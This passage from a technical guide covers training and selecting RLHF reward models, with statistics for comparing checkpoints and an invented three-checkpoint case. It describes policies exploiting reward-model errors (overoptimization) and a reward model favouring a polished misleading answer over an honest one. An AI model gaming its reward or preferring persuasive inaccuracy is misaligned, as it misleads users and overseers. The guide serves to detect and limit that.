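- **Data.** Training on all the comparisons so far worked best, particularly at KL divergences of 50 to 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000, or a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, did less well but still far better than the first round. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold score fell below zero, while the later rounds' scores stayed positive.
- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or the weights of the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one. With reward models of 160 million parameters, ensembles improved considerably and came close to training on all the data.
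- **Starting point of the policy.** Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the latest policy carried its faults forward, and its average gold score was no higher than zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a mixture of earlier weights improved steadily but could not rescue the worst runs.

The fourth round with only the latest data used as many comparisons as the first round, so fresh responses alone must have caused much of the improvement. The advantage of keeping all the data is harder to interpret, since it also meant four times as many comparisons. Wolf and colleagues did not train on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, which would have separated the effect of fresh responses from the effect of more data. The first round was also a weak baseline, because Gao and colleagues had found that reward models learn little from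 1,000 comparisons.

More comparisons from the starting policy cannot always replace fresh ones. Ono and colleagues generated up to 2.3 million pairs from that policy for the same 116,000 prompts. Beyond about a million pairs, the reward model overfitted and the trained policies got worse.

Fresh comparisons also have limits. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the reward model's scores diverged from the gold scores again once the policy had moved beyond the responses in the latest data. Fresh labels correct the reward model's mistakes on the kinds of responses the policy has already produced, but the next policy can produce responses that lead to new mistakes. Fresh labels also can't remove a bias that the annotators share.

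### Techniques, problems and costs

The next table combines these comparisons with the experiments in earlier sections. "Supported" means a direct test found a gain, "contradicted" means a direct test found a loss or no clear gain, and "both" means the tests disagree. Training compute is relative to one ordinary run.

| Technique | Random label noise | Variation between runs | New prompts or response sources | Biases shared by all the data | Training cost | Scoring cost |
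|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Supported | Untested | Supported | Contradicted | None, or a saving | Ordinary |
| Label smoothing | Both | Untested | Both | Untested | None | Ordinary |
| Margin loss | Supported | Untested | Both | Contradicted | None, but needs ratings | Ordinary |
| Iterative Data Smoothing | Supported | Untested | Untested | Untested | About a third more | Ordinary |
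| Per-batch score penalty | Untested | Untested | Supported | Supported | Almost none | Ordinary |
| GRM | Supported | Untested | Supported | Contradicted | Slight | Ordinary |
| BNRM | Supported | Untested | Supported | Supported | 1–8% more | Almost ordinary |
| Weight averaging | Supported | Supported | Supported | Untested | 4–6 times | Ordinary |
| Prediction ensemble | Supported | Supported | Both | Contradicted | 3–5 times | 3–5 times |
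| Fresh comparisons | Untested | Untested | Supported | Untested | New labels and a new run each round | Ordinary |

The two "supported" entries for shared biases are weak. The per-batch penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons but lowered it on easy ones, and BNRM remained below chance on the hard ones. The margin loss may have done well with noisy labels because the ratings kept information that the reversed labels had lost.

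The gains from different techniques do not necessarily add up when the techniques are combined. With the older base model and 40,000 comparisons, Duan and colleagues found that applying BNRM to GRM gave slightly lower accuracy on all four tests than applying it to an ordinary reward model.

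## Deciding that the reward model is done

Whether a reward model is good enough depends on its intended use. One that is safe for best-of-16 selection may still fail in a long reinforcement learning run. Before picking one of its candidates or rejecting them all, a team should decide how it will use the scores and how far it plans to move the policy.

### Selection rules that developers have published

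Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models for one epoch each, using at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds. They kept the model that did best on part of the validation data. They tried several seeds because the order of the data and the initial weights of the reward head both affected the results.

They also took two precautions worth copying. They set aside 1,913 posts for selecting models and left these out of their final evaluations. They also selected reward models using only labels that annotators had given with high confidence, setting each annotator's threshold at the level above which they expected 80% agreement with the researchers. The less confident labels stayed in the training data, where they still helped.

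The filter makes real differences between models easier to detect. If a share q of labels is correct and the errors are random, the measured accuracy gap between two models is the true gap times 2q − 1. A true gap of 4 points appears as 1.8 points when 73% of labels are correct, and as 2.4 points when 80% are. Detecting the gap takes about 40% fewer comparisons with the cleaner set. But confident labels tend to come from easy comparisons, so the filtered set underrepresents close calls.

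Other published rules are less complete. Fang and colleagues kept the "optimal" checkpoint on validation data but did not say how they measured it, which matters because loss and accuracy can rank checkpoints differently. Ouyang and colleagues chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters over one with 175 billion to save compute and because training the larger one could be unstable. They also used the finished reward model to select their supervised policy, but this does not show that the reward model itself is good.

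Malik and colleagues picked the best reward model for each combination of base model and data by benchmark score, and the Compass-V2 team relied partly on best-of-n accuracy. Ono and colleagues came closest to choosing after a trial run. They tuned each technique by the win rate of the policy it produced, but they did this for a research comparison, not to select a reward model for release.

### A decision procedure

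The following order is advice based on the experiments, not a procedure that these teams documented:

1. Use a paired test to check whether the candidates' accuracies differ by more than sampling error.
2. Compare each candidate's accuracy with annotator agreement on the same comparisons, both overall and on difficult subsets.
3. Plot the best-of-n curve under an independent judge.
4. Train a policy briefly against the best one or two candidates.
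5. Use that run to decide how far the final policy may move.

The early steps need the least compute. A candidate should drop out only if it clearly fails a step. If two candidates tie, the next step can separate them.

### Sampling error and paired tests

For an accuracy a measured on N comparisons, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a)/N).

At 70% accuracy on 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.0 percentage point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 72%. If two checkpoints had been tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 1.4 points.

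Testing both on the same comparisons is more precise. Comparisons that both checkpoints rank correctly, or both rank wrongly, carry no information about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the others. If b is the number of comparisons that only the first checkpoint ranks correctly, and c the number that only the second does, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

If the checkpoints are equally accurate, z falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

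Suppose the first checkpoint ranks 1,430 of 2,000 comparisons correctly and the second 1,400. If b = 90 comparisons are ranked correctly by only the first checkpoint and c = 60 by only the second, z is 2.4, and chance would produce a gap this large only 1.4% of the time. If b = 215 and c = 185, z is 1.5, and chance would produce a gap this large 13% of the time. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a team has to save each checkpoint's individual choices as well as its total to tell them apart.

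The test assumes that the comparisons are independent. If several share a prompt, the team can instead draw whole prompts at random with replacement, recompute the gap, and repeat this a thousand times to see how much the gap varies.

Ties will be common. If two checkpoints disagree on a tenth of comparisons, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1 point requires about 7,800 comparisons. A tie means only that this test set can't separate the checkpoints, not that they are equally good. A clear result applies only to the two checkpoints compared, and showing that one recipe is better than another requires several seeds of each.

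Choosing a model and evaluating it on the same comparisons inflates its measured accuracy, possibly by as much as the gaps between candidates. If ten models are equally accurate and each pair of them disagrees on 200 of 2,000 comparisons, the winner's measured accuracy will be about 0.8 percentage points too high on average.

### Comparing accuracy with annotator agreement

Annotator agreement is a useful reference point for a reward model's accuracy, though not a strict ceiling, as the calculations in the first section showed. If accuracy is well below agreement, the model probably needs more capacity, more data or better training. Once accuracy is close to agreement, the overall figure is little further help in choosing between candidates.

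The comparison should include annotators who did not label the training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on the labels of four groups at a time. These models matched 72.4% of the preferences of annotators in the training groups, about the same as the 72.6% agreement between annotators. Accuracy fell to 69.6% for the group left out.

An overall figure can also hide a serious weakness. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, the rate fell to 62.6% for the reward model but only to 76.4% for people.

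*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a different weakness. Its 52-billion-parameter reward model scored 86% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness where people averaged 75%. But in its three most confident errors, it preferred a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In one, the user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model strongly favoured a subtly inaccurate account.

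A team should measure accuracy separately on high-scoring responses, since a trained policy will mostly produce those. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was 74% accurate on responses from their early models, 70% on responses chosen by best-of-n sampling, and 67% on responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because two good responses are harder to tell apart. The team should therefore measure annotator agreement on the same subset before attributing the drop to the reward model.

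### Why a good best-of-n curve is not enough

The team should reject a candidate reward model if its best-of-n curve declines within the range of n they intend to use. If the curve keeps rising, the candidate still needs to be tested in a policy run if the team plans to use reinforcement learning.

Fang and colleagues compared three reward models with 3 billion parameters that did about equally well in best-of-n selection up to n=64, according to a gold reward model. Under PPO, the policies trained against two of them soon got worse. The policy trained against the third, an ordinary reward model trained on the shares of annotators' votes, did not decline as quickly, although that reward model had the lowest RewardBench accuracy of the three (71.7%, against 73.2% and 75.9%). Best-of-n selection may not have revealed the difference because best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats.

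### Training on one reward model and scoring with another

During a policy run, a second reward model can provide a quick check of the first. Bai and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Split the comparisons into two halves and train a reward model on each.
2. Train a policy against the first reward model.
3. Score the policy's responses with both models throughout training.
4. Subtract each model's average score on a shared set of responses, so that the two curves have a common zero point.

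The experiments used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. At every size, the two reward models' scores agreed closely early in training and then diverged, with the second model giving lower scores, because the policy had started to exploit errors that only the first model made. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

The team should stop and look at the responses if the second model's score starts to fall while the first's keeps rising. A gap between the scores is not in itself a reason to stop. If the first score has risen by 2.0 and the second by 1.5, the policy may still be improving, just by less than the first score indicates.

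The check can't detect errors that both models share, and Bai and colleagues warned that such errors make it inconclusive. Their two models shared the same pretraining, including a stage on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. The two halves of the data also came from the same annotation project, so a bias common among the annotators would appear in both.

In the T5 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues on summaries, reward models that shared a pretraining run with the selecting model detected less than half of the exaggeration that models from other runs detected. It is therefore better to build the second reward model on a different developer's base model, and better still to have people compare some of the responses.

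Splitting the data also leaves each model only half of it to train on. The team can train the final reward model on all the comparisons afterwards, but the check won't have tested that exact model.

Human comparisons can help check a reward model, but people and the reward model should judge the same responses. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare saved versions of their policies and found that the reward model had considerably overestimated the improvement. Much of the discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single replies to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies.

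### What to leave to the policy stage

A reward model only needs to be accurate on the outputs the policy produces. A team can limit how far the policy drifts by adding a KL penalty to the reward, or by setting a fixed KL budget and stopping the run when the divergence reaches it.

The strength of a KL penalty, unlike that of a KL budget, depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Bai and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, and their policies typically stayed below 100 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the reward. They suspected it was unnecessary. With the coefficient of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, 100 nats would take off 5 points.

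The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues, d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, gives a rough estimate of how much gain is lost when the KL budget is badly chosen. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). A policy that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence gets 85% of the largest possible gain, while one that goes to four times the peak's KL divergence gets only 61%. Stopping too early is therefore safer than stopping too late when the peak is uncertain.

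A KL budget does not directly limit harm. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting its quality, while a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour within a small budget, so the team still needs to judge the responses.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping the run early would, but the two may not be equivalent in general. At the same KL divergence, the penalized policies had higher scores from the small reward model than the unpenalized ones, so they were different policies that happened to have equal gold scores. A penalized run may need more steps to reach a given divergence, which would give it more time to exploit the reward model. If the reward model were nearly perfect, those higher scores would be real improvements, and the penalty would be better than early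 stopping.

The training settings may also matter. The team mostly used default PPO settings, and PPO already limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. The team could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

It makes sense to combine a mild penalty with checkpoint selection. The penalty slows the policy's drift when nobody is watching the run, and the team can use the independent judge to choose among the saved checkpoints. Neither method will help much if optimizing against the reward model makes the policy worse from the start.

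### When to collect new comparisons or retrain

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind improves a reward model slowly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, a gain of 3 points would take nearly seven times as many comparisons. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

Comparisons of better responses can be more useful for training a reward model. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models. They trained another on an equally large dataset drawn in equal parts from those models, best-of-n sampling and policies trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Because the datasets were the same size, the improvement must have come from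 the kind of responses compared.

Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would raise the gain by 69%. This estimate is probably optimistic, since it assumes that every round follows the same curve and that the distances covered in each round can be added together.

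The reward model's scores for a policy's responses can give an early warning without any new labels. At one stage, policies trained by Bai and colleagues told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. Their responses to harmful prompts had reached the upper end of the range of scores in the training comparisons, where the reward model had seen few examples, while their responses to ordinary prompts still scored well within that range.

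More data collected in the same way would not have fixed this problem. The annotators had been choosing the more harmful of two responses, so the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. The team partly corrected the policy by training it on a larger share of ordinary prompts, and planned to ask annotators for the best response in future.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
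|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy is far above held-out accuracy | Memorization | Retrain with fewer epochs or a lower learning rate |
| Accuracy is well below annotator agreement on familiar responses | Too little capacity or data | Try a larger base model, then more comparisons |
| The best-of-n curve falls within the intended range | Errors on high-scoring responses | Label pairs of high-scoring responses and retrain |
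| The policy gets worse only beyond the planned KL divergence | Unfamiliar responses | Stop earlier and keep the reward model |
| New annotators mostly disagree with the old labels in one direction | A shared bias | Relabel the affected comparisons and retrain |
| The policy's model family or the prompts change | A different use | Repeat the tests and retrain if they fail |

### A hypothetical case with three checkpoints

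All the figures in this example are invented. A team has trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 60,000 comparisons and wants to use it for PPO, moving the policy by about 30 nats. It has three candidate models, each from a complete training run, and 2,000 held-out comparisons. For the best-of-n test, the team samples responses to 500 prompts, and a judge from another model family compares each selected response with a random one.

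| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Held-out loss | 0.560 | 0.574 | 0.641 |
| Held-out loss after rescaling the scores | 0.558 | 0.555 | 0.572 |
| Held-out accuracy | 70.0% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy where the longer response is worse | 60.0% | 59.5% | 53.5% |
| Best-of-4 win rate | 60% | 61% | 62% |
| Best-of-16 win rate | 67% | 69% | 68% |
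| Best-of-64 win rate | 71% | 74% | 66% |
| Best-of-256 win rate | 72% | 76% | 61% |

A has the lowest loss, C the highest accuracy and B the best results at large n. B's loss is higher than A's almost entirely because B's scores are larger, since the difference nearly disappears after rescaling.

C's lead in accuracy is weak evidence that it is the best of the three. Between A and C, only C is right on 146 comparisons and only A on 114, so z is 2.0. A cutoff of about 2.4 is more appropriate because there are three pairs to test. The other two gaps are smaller, with z at 1.5 between A and B and 1.0 between B and C. Annotators agree with each other on 73% of these comparisons. All three candidates are reasonably close to that rate, so the team has no reason to reject any of them yet.

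C does much worse than A on the difficult subset, the 800 comparisons in which the longer response is worse. A alone is right on 80 of them and C alone on 28 (z = 5.0). C seems to have gained its extra accuracy by relying more on length. The problem also shows up in best-of-n sampling, where C's win rate falls from 68% at n=16 to 61% at n=256, so the team rejects C.

The judge compares the best-of-256 selections of A and B directly to separate the two. The selections differ on 400 prompts, and B's wins on 225 of these, for a z of 2.5. B is ahead, but the team runs PPO with both because best-of-n can miss failures that appear in policy training. The team puts the two models' scores on a common scale and continues training to a KL of 40 nats, beyond the planned limit. The next table gives win rates against the starting policy on 500 prompts.

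| KL divergence | Policy trained with A | Policy trained with B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 58% | 59% |
| 10 nats | 64% | 66% |
| 20 nats | 68% | 71% |
| 30 nats | 69% | 72% |
| 40 nats | 68% | 66% |

The team chooses B and lowers the KL budget from 30 nats to 20. Training to 30 nats would add only 1 point, which is less than the standard error of 2 points, and would bring the policy closer to the decline at 40. If the product needed a policy at 40 nats, A would be the safer choice.

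The decline at 40 nats is not a reason to retrain, because the final policy will stop well before that point. Before the final run, the team sets a criterion for retraining. Annotators will compare 1,000 pairs of responses from the finished policy, with two people labelling each pair. If B's accuracy on these pairs is more than 5 points below the annotators' agreement, the team will collect about 10,000 more comparisons from that policy, add them to the old ones and train a new reward model. This threshold is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, so chance alone is unlikely to trigger retraining.

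If the judge's win rate starts falling before 20 nats in the final run, the team will stop training, keep the best earlier checkpoint, and label pairs of the highest-scoring responses to find out what went wrong. If the team later switches to a policy from another model family, it will repeat the short PPO run before using B again, even if B's held-out accuracy has not changed.
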